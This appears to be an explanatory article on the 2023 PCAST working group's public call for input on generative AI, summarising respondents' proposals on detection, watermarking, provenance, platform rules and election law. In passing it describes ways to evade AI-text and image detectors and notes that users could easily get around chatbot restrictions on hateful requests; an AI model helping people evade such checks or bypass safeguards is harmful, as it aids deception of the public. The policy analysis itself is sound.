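# The 2023 Public Call for Input by the PCAST Working Group on Generative AI

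## What did the working group ask, and who answered?

On 13 May 2023 a working group of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside experts that advises the US president, asked the public for ideas about generative AI. Generative AI systems are trained on large data sets and produce text, images, audio, video or other output from a prompt. The best known at the time was ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released six months earlier. The group wanted to know how people could still find trustworthy information, how the country should respond to AI-generated deception, and how to keep machine-written messages from drowning out citizens who contact their elected representatives.

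Several terms recur in the call and the answers. Misinformation is false or misleading content, regardless of intent, while disinformation is content spread to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, image or video that convincingly shows something that did not happen. Detection means judging from the content alone whether an AI system produced it. Provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how it has been changed since. A watermark is a signal put into AI output during generation so that software can recognise the output later. Unlike detection, provenance and watermarks help only if somebody attached them beforehand.

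### PCAST and its working group

President Biden established his PCAST by executive order in January 2021. Its members come from industry, universities and non-profit organisations, and 27 of them attended the meeting of 18 and 19 May 2023, according to PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023). PCAST's slide briefing from that summer, *Advancing Public Engagement with the Sciences* (2023), describes how the council produces a report. A working group studies a topic, gathers information from interested parties and writes a draft, which the full council discusses and votes on in public. Federal agencies neither review nor approve the result, because the recommendations have to reflect the council's independent judgement. A working group therefore cannot advise the president on its own, and a suggestion from the public becomes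 advice only if it is included in a draft and the council approves it.

The comments are public because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that generally requires outside bodies advising the executive branch to hold open meetings and let the public inspect the papers they receive. Under the standing rules on its *Next Meeting* page, PCAST treats every written or oral comment as a public document and posts it on its website. It accepts written comments of up to ten pages at any time, as long as they are not business marketing.

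The working group had nine members. Its co-leads, as ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reported, were Laura Greene, a physicist and chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. The other seven, with the posts they held in 2023, were:

- Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia
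- Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft
- Jon Levin, economist and dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Business
- Saul Perlmutter, Nobel laureate in physics at the University of California, Berkeley
- Bill Press, computer scientist and biologist at the University of Texas at Austin
- Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip maker AMD
- Phil Venables, chief information security officer of Google Cloud

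Five of the group's nine members worked in universities or research laboratories, and four worked in companies that build AI systems or the hardware for them. None came from a newsroom, an election office or a civil rights organisation, although the group's questions concerned all of these. PBS's *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe for individuals* (2023) reported that Biden had discussed the risks and opportunities of AI with the full council on 4 April, but the call does not mention that meeting.

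### The call and its terms

PCAST published the invitation as a blog post. Its *Blogs* page has similar posts on nutrition research, groundwater and cyber-physical resilience, which is the ability of systems such as the power grid to withstand failures and attacks.

PCAST opened the call with the benefits of generative AI. Scientists were using it to design drugs, proteins and materials, and office workers were using it to write code, prepare presentations and summarise documents. It might one day advise healthcare professionals. PCAST then warned that malicious users could create disinformation, run misinformation campaigns and impersonate people. Without safeguards, the technology could also deepen polarisation, worsen bias and inequity, and threaten democracy by making it hard for citizens to understand events. The group also listed violations of privacy and damage to intellectual property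 rights. It said its task was to build on existing federal work, such as the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and then make recommendations to the president.

Submissions could be at most five pages long, half of what PCAST normally allows. They had to contain "actionable ideas" and leave out proprietary information and anything else unfit for publication. Respondents were to email them to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) by 1 August 2023, with "Generative AI" in the subject line, and state which questions they were addressing. The group said it could not commit to corresponding about every submission but might invite some contributors to present their ideas.

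The deadline appears to have been added after the call was published. On 15 May Steve Pierson, director of science policy at the American Statistical Association, posted the text of the call to the association's members. That copy, *PCAST Invites Public Comment on Generative AI* (Pierson 2023), has no closing date and points readers to two other government consultations, while the archived version points to three. OSTP dated the third 23 May, so somebody must have edited the page after publication. *PCAST Discusses AI Implications* (2023), from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), gives the deadline as 31 December. Perhaps an intermediate version of the page carried that date, or COSSA made a mistake. Either way, social scientists who relied on COSSA's newsletter had reason to think that they could respond in the autumn.

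### The five questions

The group said it especially welcomed answers to five questions. The numbers here follow Pierson's copy, and respondents who numbered their answers used the same order.

1. Now that convincing images, audio and text are easy to generate on a massive scale, how can people keep reliable access to information they can verify and trust? And how can anyone be certain that a particular piece of media really comes from its claimed source?
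2. What is the best way to deal with malicious actors who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe and understand?
3. Which technologies, policies and infrastructure could help to detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
4. How can the country make sure that AI-generated noise does not drown out the public's engagement with elected representatives?
5. How can everyone, including leaders in science, politics, industry and education, learn to identify AI-generated misinformation, impersonation and manipulation?

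Question 1 combines two questions, because a technical system might prove that a video came from a particular broadcaster without giving anyone a reason to believe the broadcaster. At least one respondent answered the two parts separately. Question 4 differs from the rest because the problem it raises can occur without any false information. Ten thousand machine-written letters to a senator could all be accurate and still make it impossible for staff to tell what constituents think.

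The list is much narrower than the preamble. None of the five questions concerns bias, privacy or intellectual property, which the group had just named as dangers, and none concerns beneficial uses, although the call also invited ideas on how to promote them. The group narrowed the list deliberately, planning to start with disinformation and might later request input on other aspects of generative AI. Tao publicised the call on his blog, and a link post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, repeated the group's account of its plans. The group wanted ways to detect and counter AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes and limit their harm, without sacrificing free speech or the contact between citizens and elected officials that a healthy democracy depends on. The LessWrong poster noted that the call did not seem to be specifically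 about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or something comparable, but wondered whether the subject might come up.

That statement limits the acceptable answers in a way that the five questions leave mostly implicit. A government could reduce disinformation by licensing speakers or ordering platforms to delete posts, and it could reduce noise by making it harder to write to Congress, but the group had ruled out such measures.

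*Re* (2023), a blog reply to Tao dated 15 May, disputed the framing. It argued that developers of language models had misunderstood journalism, research and scholarship, which consist of producing evidence and logical support for statements, not generating probable responses to prompts. On this view, the problem begins with the design of the systems, before any malicious actor uses them.

### Three formal requests alongside the call

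The working group also encouraged its readers to answer three formal requests from federal agencies. One, from OSTP, concerned employers' use of automated tools to surveil, monitor and manage workers. Another, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concerned AI accountability policy. The third, also from OSTP, was meant to gather material for a National AI Strategy, and its terms were much more formal than those of the PCAST call.

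| | PCAST working group's call | OSTP's request on national AI priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Blog post | Notice in the Federal Register |
| Questions | 5 | 29 |
| Length limit | 5 pages | 10 pages, excluding cover page and references |
| Deadline | 1 August 2023 | 7 July 2023, 5 p.m. |
| How to submit | Email | The regulations.gov portal; no email or fax |

OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked respondents to identify themselves by type, for instance as an academic institution, an advocacy group or a member of the public, and to respond only once. OSTP promised to consider each comment, and its policy was to post all comments on the portal in full. The working group did not ask respondents to classify themselves or promise to consider everything it received. This informality probably helped busy professors and retired engineers,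 since sending an email takes less effort than filing a comment under a docket number, but it also makes it harder to find out how many people wrote and who they were.

The two consultations also overlapped. OSTP asked how the United States should address the challenges that AI-generated content poses to the information ecosystem, elections and participatory policymaking, which is close to questions 1 to 4 of the PCAST call. Its question about how to equip individuals to interact with AI systems is close to question 5. OSTP named five other requests whose answers it would draw on for the strategy, including the NTIA and worker surveillance requests, but the PCAST call was not among them. Somebody who wrote only to the working group therefore had no assurance that the people drafting the national strategy would see the letter.

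### The eleven published entries

The largest known set of answers is in PCAST's (2023) compilation of comments for 20 July to 1 September. Its section on generative AI contains eleven entries under the heading "from individuals". The table lists the questions each respondent claimed to address.

| Date | Respondent | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Rohit Anabheri Venkata, small-business owner | 1–5 |
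| 27 July | Vince Minerva, member of the public | 1 |
| 31 July | Francesca Tripodi (University of North Carolina) and Justin Reich (MIT) | 3, 5 |
| 31 July | Mack Blackburn, Roopa Vasan and Victor Miranda (Leidos, a government technology contractor) | 1, 3, 5 |
| 1 August | David Broniatowski (George Washington University), with Valerie Reyna (Cornell) | 1–5 |
| 1 August | Susan Ariel Aaronson and Adam Zable (George Washington University), with Valerie Reyna | 1, 4 |
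| 1 August | Nidhi Rastogi, on behalf of the Rochester Institute of Technology | 1–4 |
| 1 August | Eoghan Stafford (Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation), writing personally | 2 |
| 2 August | Emily Ma, survey on ChatGPT in schools | None |
| 8 August | Yonah Welker, note on disability-centred AI policy | None |
| 14 August | Tyler Jaynes, note on neurotechnology | None |

Four entries are dated the day of the deadline and three are late. All the respondents who wrote on time addressed at least one of the five questions, but none of the late ones named any. Ma sent a paper on a survey of about 70 students, parents and teachers. It ends with a recommendation that schools cut back on take-home assignments. Jaynes, a researcher in Utah, asked for stronger US regulation of neurotechnologies, a subject outside the call. Welker's entry is a few lines about a UNESCO meeting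 in Paris. It begins with "Also", so it probably followed a longer message, which the compilation does not include.

Respondents labelled six answers as addressing question 1, five as addressing question 3, and four each as addressing questions 2, 4 and 5. Two of Rastogi's headings don't match her text, however. Under question 3 she discussed noise between citizens and their representatives, which is the subject of question 4, and under question 4 she discussed the teaching of skills, which is the subject of question 5. Counted by content, question 3 has four answers and question 5 has five. The differences mean little with so few letters, but the answers were spread across all five questions.

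The eleven entries name sixteen people, whose views are not all independent. Reyna signed two of the letters, and both came from the same federally funded research institute on trustworthy AI, although the signatories stressed that they spoke for themselves. University researchers wrote four of the eight letters that answered the questions. Most of the other authors were also professionals. Two entries fit poorly under the heading "individuals" because Rastogi wrote for her university and the Leidos staff presented their employer's experience as their credentials. Stafford, by contrast, said that he did not speak for his organisation.

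PCAST was lax in compiling the submissions. It published Venkata's eleven-page attachment, which was more than double the limit, and included Minerva's paper twice. The cover note above Ma's survey is the one Stafford wrote and signed, evidently because of a copying error. Whatever Ma wrote to introduce the survey is therefore missing.

### Letters outside the file, and what is missing

Several organisations published their own letters, none of which is among the eleven entries. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, 2023), a research and advocacy group, responded first, with a preliminary statement on 14 May, the day after the call. Accountable Tech (2023), a non-profit that campaigns for structural reform of the information ecosystem, wrote on 31 July, mainly about questions 1, 2 and 4. The Leadership Conference and ADL (2023) sent a joint letter on 1 August. The Leadership Conference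 on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, and ADL, the Anti-Defamation League, works against antisemitism and other forms of hate. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge published its submission as *Reply Comments to PCAST on Generative AI*. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, also responded and stressed the role academic research should play.

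The September compilation is not a full record of what people wrote to the working group in those weeks, because it omits letters from Accountable Tech and from the Leadership Conference with ADL that fall within its dates. PCAST labelled the file's comments on generative AI "from individuals" and its comments on cyber-physical resilience "from organizations", so staff may have sorted the mail by type of sender and put the organisations' letters on generative AI somewhere else. The file's cover nonetheless repeats the promise that all public comments will go on the website.

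The gaps in dates are larger. The compilation that PCAST (2023) made for its May meeting stops on 10 May, three days before the call went out, and the September one starts on 20 July, so neither covers the ten weeks in between, when the call was new. PCAST lists separate comment files for its meetings of 27 and 28 July and of 1 December, which on the usual pattern would cover those weeks and the period after 1 September. The surviving letters are therefore not enough to establish the total number of responses. The count of eleven covers only one category of sender over six weeks, so it does not measure public interest.

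The known letters probably under-represent people who answered promptly in May and June, and people who wrote in the autumn after COSSA told them they still could. In both groups, letters from private individuals are the hardest to find, because an advocacy organisation posts its letter on its website and a private citizen usually does not. Letters from organisations without a public archive, including companies, may be missing for the same reason. None of the eleven entries is from a news organisation, an election authority, a developer of a leading chatbot or a legislator's office, although question 4 was about AI-generated mail that legislators' staff would have to read.

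## How did respondents propose to establish what is authentic?

Respondents who answered questions 1 and 3 could choose between two main technical approaches, detection and the use of watermarks or provenance records. Several respondents doubted that either would be enough and wanted to strengthen news sources, search engines or the AI systems.

### Detection and its errors

The most careful account of detection in PCAST's September compilation came from Mack Blackburn, Roopa Vasan and Victor Miranda of the contractor Leidos. They granted that software could identify AI-written text in the short term but saw no reason to expect this to last. The best methods of the time scored between 0.79 and 0.99 on a measure called AUROC, with lower scores on text from newer and larger language models such as GPT-J and NeoX.

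A detector scores each text for how machine-made it looks. AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. At 0.99 the detector ranks one pair in a hundred the wrong way round, and at 0.79 about one in five. The figures are out of date, since GPT-J and NeoX were already well behind ChatGPT in 2023.

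The prediction that detection will get harder has a mathematical basis. Let d measure how far AI text differs statistically from human text, from 0 when the two are indistinguishable to 1 when they never overlap. A detector that wrongly flags a fraction x of human texts can then flag at most x + d of the AI texts. Averaging that limit over all values of x, and remembering that no detector can flag more than 100%, gives a ceiling:

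AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

If d is 0.5, no detector can score above 0.875, and if d is 0.1, the ceiling is about 0.6. But d may not shrink as models improve, because developers train chatbots to be helpful, which may leave them with a recognisable style however capable they become. The Leidos staff claimed only that there was no guarantee that anyone would be able to tell human from AI text "by examining a single text alone". Small differences add up over many texts, so an account that posts hundreds of messages is easier to identify than the author of one letter.

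They also described a way to evade detection. Some AI systems answer prompts with retrieved passages that people wrote. Someone could use such a system to put those passages in a misleading new context, and a detector would probably classify the result as human-written.

They also worried that a student might get a lower grade because software wrongly attributed an assignment to AI. They mentioned a test, without giving a reference, in which software made this mistake with up to 20% of students. Detectors at the time also disproportionately mistook English text by non-native speakers for AI output.

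Even much lower error rates do damage when people wrote most of the texts. Suppose schools collect 10,000 essays, AI wrote 500 of them, and the detector catches 90% of those 500.

| False-positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 20% | 450 | 1,900 | 81% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, more than half of the accusations are against honest students. If AI had written half the essays, the same detector would produce 4,500 correct accusations and only 250 false ones. But each honest student would still have a 5% risk of being falsely accused per essay, and over ten essays the chance of at least one false accusation would be 40% if the errors were independent. Emily Ma, whose survey of schools is in the same file, considered detectors such as Turnitin much too fallible to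 justify decisive action, so she wanted fewer take-home assignments.

Several respondents called the contest between AI generators and detectors an arms race, but they drew different conclusions. Rohit Anabheri Venkata, the small-business owner, thought the competition could stimulate progress and proposed building detectors into social media and news sites. Nidhi Rastogi of the Rochester Institute of Technology wanted the federal government to encourage companies to offer the public a detector as an app and a website. But a forger could use the same app to revise a fake until it passed. David Broniatowski and Valerie Reyna concluded that technology alone would not be enough. Public Knowledge (2023) was more pessimistic. It said that people could defeat some image detectors by copying, resaving, shrinking or cropping a picture, that many systems worked poorly in languages other than English,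 and that the tools were unlikely to keep pace with state-backed propagandists.

The American Statistical Association (2023), in its 18 July submission, also expected imperfect results but had more faith in statistics. It suggested combining several classifiers to reduce errors, flagging news items that differ sharply from other coverage, and grouping posts with a common theme so that the public could recognise coordinated deception. It acknowledged that some of these groups would turn out to be accurate news. Flagging unusual items has the same problem, because a genuine scoop also differs from all other coverage on the day it appears.

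Examining groups of posts avoids the need to determine whether AI wrote any particular one. Public Knowledge pointed out that several large platforms were already looking for networks of accounts that amplify each other, batches of accounts created at the same moment, and floods of hashtags. The Leidos staff wanted platforms to go further and use classifiers such as Botometer to show users whether an account belonged to a person or a bot. Those labels could also be wrong, and mislabeling a person as a bot would discredit everything they post.

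### Watermarks and records of origin

To watermark text, an AI system can use a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two halves before choosing each word, then slightly favour words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In a text of 200 words, a human writer would use about 100 of them, give or take 7. Chance would produce a count of 140 or more less than once in ten million texts. If someone rewrites the text until the count falls to 112, little evidence remains, because about one human text in twenty would reach that number.

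A watermark can therefore give strong evidence that a particular system produced a text, with far fewer false alarms than detection. It does not help with systems whose developers do not apply it, and anyone can run an openly published model without one. Developers could instead log all output and compare suspicious texts with the log. This would identify exact copies almost without error, but it would reduce users' privacy and would also miss text from open models.

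Broniatowski and Reyna called watermarking "an excellent start" but said more research was needed. The paper they cited, however, is about watermarking neural networks to help prove who owns them, not about watermarking their output. The American Statistical Association listed mandatory watermarks among the approaches that would probably not work. It considered them "at best temporary patches", because foreign actors would ignore US rules and domestic ones would find loopholes.

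The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Watermarks can identify output from cooperative companies, which would catch people who use a mainstream chatbot and don't try to hide it, but not a foreign intelligence service with its own model. The statisticians' objection also applies to part of their own plan, a voluntary standard for tagging AI content, which deceivers would find even easier to avoid.

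Signed records let honest publishers vouch for their material. A camera or editing program records who made a file, when, and with what changes. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the scene in front of the camera was real or that the caption is true.

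Some of this technology existed in 2023. Public Knowledge mentioned Adobe's image generator Firefly, which attached a label with the date and the tools used. It also mentioned the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a consortium of technology, media and consumer products companies that had launched a common standard for such records. In a letter to OSTP that September, US senators Hickenlooper and Thune (2023) described C2PA's standards as a way to verify the origin and history of images, video, audio and electronic documents.

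Four respondents recommended blockchains, which are ledgers copied across many computers so that nobody can secretly change an old entry. Venkata wanted to record the origin and every edit of content in an "unalterable chain of trust", and Rastogi proposed a similar traceable record. The Leidos staff thought that social media platforms could catalogue the originator of each image and then confidently label it as natural or AI-generated. The American Statistical Association wanted verified sources only for specific claims with a direct and significant impact on society.

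These respondents expected too much from the ledger. It can show that somebody registered a particular file by a certain date, but not that the entry is true. A forger could register a deepfake as an original photograph, and an honest user who resaves a genuine photograph creates a new file whose hash matches no entry. The confident labels that the Leidos staff imagined would require a trusted party to check images before registration, and none of the four explained who that would be. If such a party existed, its signature would provide most of the assurance, and the blockchain would mainly add a public date.

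Under any of these systems, a missing mark is weak evidence of forgery unless nearly all genuine material carries one. Suppose one genuine photograph in ten has a signed record and no forgery does. Since nine in ten genuine photographs also lack a record, a missing record multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If 99% of genuine photographs had one, a missing record would multiply the odds by 100. A newspaper can benefit from signing its pictures immediately, but the public can treat unsigned pictures as suspect only after almost everyone has adopted the system.

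The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023), which advocates for civil liberties online, praised the Content Authenticity Initiative for letting photographers attach the creator's details, date, time, location and edits to their work. But it warned that restricting or conditioning the distribution of AI-generated images could suppress protected expression, such as a project that used AI to show how North American and European cities would look if they were bombed as Syrian cities were. Conditions on distribution could also hurt people with genuine pictures, because a witness to police violence, for example, may have good reason to leave out their name and location.

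The Computing Community Consortium urged clear disclosure of every entity that contributes to a piece of media or text. This is much broader than marking AI output, since it would presumably include photographers, editors and the companies behind their software. The consortium expected solutions to take time and require policy, technology and education together. It considered academic research especially suited to the task because of its long time horizons and lack of bias. That is plausible, although the consortium's members would benefit from funding for such research.

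Public Knowledge preferred labels as the least invasive way for platforms to handle synthetic content. It suggested that platforms ask users to declare AI content at upload, look for watermarks, use their existing fact-checking partners, or share fingerprints of known AI-generated items, as they already do for child sexual abuse material. At a minimum, it said, platforms should label AI content in paid advertising, including political advertising. The group also recommended ranking some content lower, prohibiting it in certain contexts such as elections, and reporting how much AI content each platform carries. It opposed blanket removal because much AI content is harmless or entertaining.

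Experimental evidence suggests that even accurate labels may not protect users. A witness told the Senate of Canada that the labels many platforms put on deepfakes had no discernible effect on how much of this content users saw. Even a blackout box that users had to click through did not change how credible they found the content. Provenance was also still unsettled in 2026, when *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) argued for what it called reproducible provenance.

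### Helping people find reliable sources

Broniatowski, a systems engineer, and Reyna, who studies decision-making, devoted only a few lines of their letter to watermarks. They worried less that bad information would outnumber good than that people would be unable to find the good among so much material. Their main evidence was a 2022 study in which Broniatowski and colleagues found that posts about COVID-19 were more likely to draw on high-quality sources than posts about other health topics. Broniatowski and Reyna therefore expected that a flood of poor AI content might motivate people to look for something better.

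On this basis, they recommended that search engines rank content from high-quality sources higher, and that those sources, including government websites, communicate a clear "bottom-line gist", because people find information more compelling when they can grasp its basic meaning. They also suggested marking content from official sources as credible, because they had found that people shared government information about COVID-19 more than information from even high-quality news outlets. But they advised caution, since elected representatives sometimes spread misinformation.

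The evidence supports less than they hoped. Francesca Tripodi and Justin Reich, in another letter PCAST published, cited research in which misleading content received more engagement than trustworthy content regardless of partisanship. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because the earlier one concerns what people post, not how strongly their audience reacts. Neither shows how people behave when machines produce most of what they see. Better ranking also requires something good to rank, and Tripodi and Reich warned that there is almost nothing reliable online about some topics.

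To counter malicious actors, Broniatowski and Reyna recommended starting with the grievances those actors exploit. Social media manipulators had for years promoted discord by exploiting existing divisions in American society. In the long run, they argued, the best defence was to address the sources of these divisions through empathy and mutual understanding between communities. In the short run, they wanted research on whether the manipulators' tactics actually change anyone's beliefs, so that the government could prioritise its countermeasures. This is sensible advice, but the long-term part is a task for society as a whole, and the letter offers little that PCAST could have turned into instructions for an agency.

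Their answer to question 3 was more concrete. They proposed governing platform design the way governments regulate buildings, with a combination of law, voluntary standards and codes of good practice. Broniatowski's research on Facebook had persuaded them that policymakers should look beyond algorithms to a platform's whole architecture, which can help or hinder attempts to counter malicious content. Building codes have changed to reduce fire risks, prevent lead poisoning and save energy, and platform rules could likewise incorporate new findings. The comparison works best for features that inspectors can check without judging what anyone says, and less well where experts do not yet agree on which designs are safe. The two also wanted to train specialist "translators" from a wide range of backgrounds to explain technical findings to different communities.

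Public Knowledge considered the decline of local news the most important problem under question 1, ahead of any technical problem, because disinformation fills the gaps left by closed newsrooms. It asked the White House to support the Community News and Small Business Support Act, which would give one tax credit to small businesses that advertise in local news and another to newsrooms that hire or retain local reporters. It opposed the rival Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have let news organisations bargain collectively with platforms over advertising revenue. It thought that bill would favour media consolidation, discourage content moderation and create few reporting jobs. More local journalism would help with the first half of question 1, the supply of trustworthy information, but would do less to establish whether a video on a stranger's account is genuine.

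The American Statistical Association proposed measuring reliability directly, with an "integrity score" for articles, broadcasts and images based on a source's record of accuracy. It suggested that politicians and news anchors could have scores too. In its hypothetical example, an article in the *New York Times* had a 0.95 probability of being true and one in *The Times* of London had a 0.98 probability. The association also suggested a second signal, based on how closely a source is connected to others with good records.

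The association recognised that such scores might create an echo chamber and thought rewarding originality could counteract this. A more basic problem is that it described accuracy partly as agreement with coverage in selected benchmark publications, so a reporter who corrected an error they had all made would lose points. An outlet's average score also reveals little about its least typical article, which is often the one readers most need to check.

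### Requirements for AI systems

Vince Minerva interpreted question 1 as being about whether people can trust AI systems. He wanted NIST to write requirements for AI systems modeled on its Special Publication 800-171, which covers the protection of sensitive but unclassified government information on outside computer systems. Agencies write that document's 14 families of security requirements into contracts, and the Defense Department requires a large share of its more than 100,000 suppliers to comply.

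Minerva proposed 17 families for AI, drawn mostly from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights:

- **Performance:** accuracy, reliability, robustness, resiliency and validity
- **Protection of people and data:** safety, security, privacy and fairness
- **Openness:** transparency, accountability, and explainability and interpretability
- **Management:** planning, risk management, supply chain risk management, ongoing monitoring, and testing and evaluation

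Minerva listed the families alphabetically, but they are grouped here for convenience. Each family would contain basic and more detailed requirements, and a companion document would explain how companies could certify their own compliance or undergo an outside audit. He reasoned that most companies with enough computing power to run large language models already sell to the federal government, so the government could influence them through contracts without waiting for a new law.

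This was one of the most practical suggestions in the file because it named an agency, a document to use as a template and a way to enforce the rules. But it fits the question poorly. A model that meets all 17 families can still write a persuasive lie if the user words the request innocently, and none of the families requires a system to mark its output. Contracts also wouldn't bind foreign developers or people who run open models at home.

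Public Knowledge wanted something firmer than the voluntary commitments AI companies had just made to the White House, because many of the same companies had failed to protect privacy or moderate harmful content under earlier voluntary standards. It favoured an expert agency for digital platforms, and perhaps for AI, that could set standards and audit algorithms. Since most disinformation is constitutionally protected speech, it wanted narrow rules about harmful uses, whether the material came from generative AI, Photoshop or a foreign troll farm.

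Susan Ariel Aaronson and Adam Zable, writing with Reyna, applied the idea of provenance to training data. They argued that users cannot judge a chatbot's answers unless developers disclose what data they used and where it came from. They asked Congress to have the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, write disclosure rules for the data behind AI. They also recommended a national privacy law and incentives for platforms to share data with verified researchers. Another recommendation was a review of web scraping, the automated copying of websites, that would consider licensing AI companies that scrape. They conceded that full openness about data could compromise safety and security.

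Disclosing a model's sources might help experts find gaps and errors in them. It would not make individual answers reliable, because a model can invent things that appear nowhere in its training data. The Leidos staff gave the example of legal documents drafted with AI that cited nonexistent court cases.

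## How did respondents propose to protect citizens and democratic participation?

Few respondents expected detectors and labels to stop a determined propagandist. In answer to questions 2, 4 and 5, they proposed to protect citizens through tests of AI models, criminal and election law, schools, and the way officials consult the public. Only Broniatowski and Reyna started with the audience, wanting to resolve the social grievances that manipulators exploit.

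### Testing models for misuse by autocrats

In a letter that PCAST published, Eoghan Stafford, a political scientist who studies autocratic regimes, warned about malicious use of AI by governments. He argued that censorship, influence campaigns and surveillance used to require a lot of labour, and that AI lets regimes carry them out more reliably and on a larger scale. He thought the leaders of established autocracies were the most likely offenders, but he also worried about elected leaders with autocratic ambitions.

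Stafford concentrated on foundation models, which are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many tasks. These models often have abilities that their designers did not anticipate and may not notice at first, so he wanted somebody to look for dangerous ones before the public gets access. Some developers already let outside researchers test models early, but he thought the methods needed much more work. He proposed that the federal government proceed in three steps:

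1. Fund research into which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them rigorously.
2. Turn the results into common standards for auditors, as part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.
3. Eventually require companies to submit their most advanced models to independent audits before release, and to add safeguards against any misuse the auditors discover.

Auditors would go through a list of tactics and ask whether the model lets a government automate each one, making it more effective, more extensive or cheaper. The list covered disinformation, including fabricated evidence and fake personas, and the use of spyware against dissidents and journalists. Stafford cited Russia, China and Cuba, which had already given social media bots AI-generated profile pictures. The known operations targeted foreigners, but he noted that a government could use the same methods on its own citizens.

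The order of the steps is sensible, because auditors need to know what to measure before a legal duty to pass an audit is of much use. But many of the abilities on Stafford's list are ordinary writing skills. A model that can write an emotional appeal for a charity can also write one for a dictator, so nearly every capable model would fail an audit that tested only for ability. Auditors would have to estimate how much more a regime could achieve with the model than with its existing staff and software, and then check whether the safeguards work. Like Minerva's contract rules, a US requirement would not reach foreign developers or users of open models.

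Audits would do even less about the "liar's dividend", a problem that Stafford mentioned in a footnote. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a government can dismiss genuine footage of torture as synthetic without using an AI model itself. Stafford inferred the danger of AI-written propaganda from its low cost, the ease of testing many versions of a message, and the possibility of tailoring each one to its reader. He did not estimate how persuasive such propaganda is.

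### Existing laws and new duties

Accountable Tech (2023) thought the government could act against much election manipulation immediately, because federal law has no exemption for AI. The Ku Klux Klan Act, the Civil Rights Act of 1957 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibit various kinds of interference with the right to vote, online and offline. Someone who circulates a fabricated video of threats at a polling station to keep people away may therefore already be breaking the law. The organisation thought a developer might also be liable, for instance if it marketed a chatbot as a new kind of search engine and the chatbot gave many people false voting information. It conceded that the laws on foreign agents and campaign finance have large loopholes, but wanted the government to enforce them aggressively against foreign interference.

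Accountable Tech asked the White House to press for clarification where the law was unclear. It wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to consider whether the ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deepfakes in political advertisements. It also supported a bill that would establish that generative AI companies cannot rely on Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The threat of lawsuits would give companies a reason to restrict deepfakes, and people defamed by deepfakes could sue. Accountable Tech welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House as a first step but did not consider them a substitute for binding rules.

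Accountable Tech's most ambitious request was a ban on advertising based on tracking people, which it had petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, to adopt in 2021. It argued that generative AI made a ban more urgent because campaigns could soon tailor an advertisement to each voter's weaknesses. A ban would restrict the tracking data rather than the AI, so it would also work against targeted messages written by people. It would not affect a campaign that sends the same falsehood to everyone.

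The Leadership Conference and ADL drew on their work on hate and harassment to answer question 2. Some AI programs refused openly hateful requests, but users could easily get around many of the restrictions. The two organisations asked legislators to check whether laws on stalking, the publication of private addresses, intimate images, defamation and election interference cover AI-generated material, and to adjust penalties where AI makes the harm worse. They reasoned that a fabricated intimate image can hurt its victim much as a real one does.

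They asked more of companies than Accountable Tech did. They argued that AI developers were in the best position to prevent abuse because they had put the products on the market. Developers could do this through risk assessments, work to reduce bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The organisations wanted social media platforms to label AI content automatically instead of relying, as TikTok did, on users to declare it. They also wanted platforms to verify the accounts of election officials and build a public database of AI-generated content about elections and politics. Several of these duties depend on recognising AI content, and the organisations did not explain how platforms would do that when the creator wants to hide it.

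Public Citizen (2023), a public interest organisation with more than 500,000 members, proposed the strongest measures. It would have preferred an extended pause in the development of generative AI but did not expect one, so it proposed a ban on deepfakes (starting with elections), a legal duty to label all AI-generated content, and licences for organisations that operate large language models. It also wanted the US Defense Department to withdraw its request for a contractor to develop deepfake tools for the battlefield, arguing that the country could hardly demand restraint from others while using deepfakes abroad.

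### The free-speech objection

Some respondents wanted to punish disinformation itself. Rohit Anabheri Venkata proposed rules against creating or distributing AI-generated disinformation, "stringent penalties" for misuse, and perhaps a cap on the volume of AI content in public forums. Nidhi Rastogi wanted laws that "mandate truth in data and content dissemination" and penalise people who intentionally spread disinformation. She also suggested limiting AI content on social media, especially around elections. Venkata said that regulation must be balanced against free speech, and Rastogi asked for strong institutions committed to it, but neither explained how a government could enforce such laws without restricting speech.

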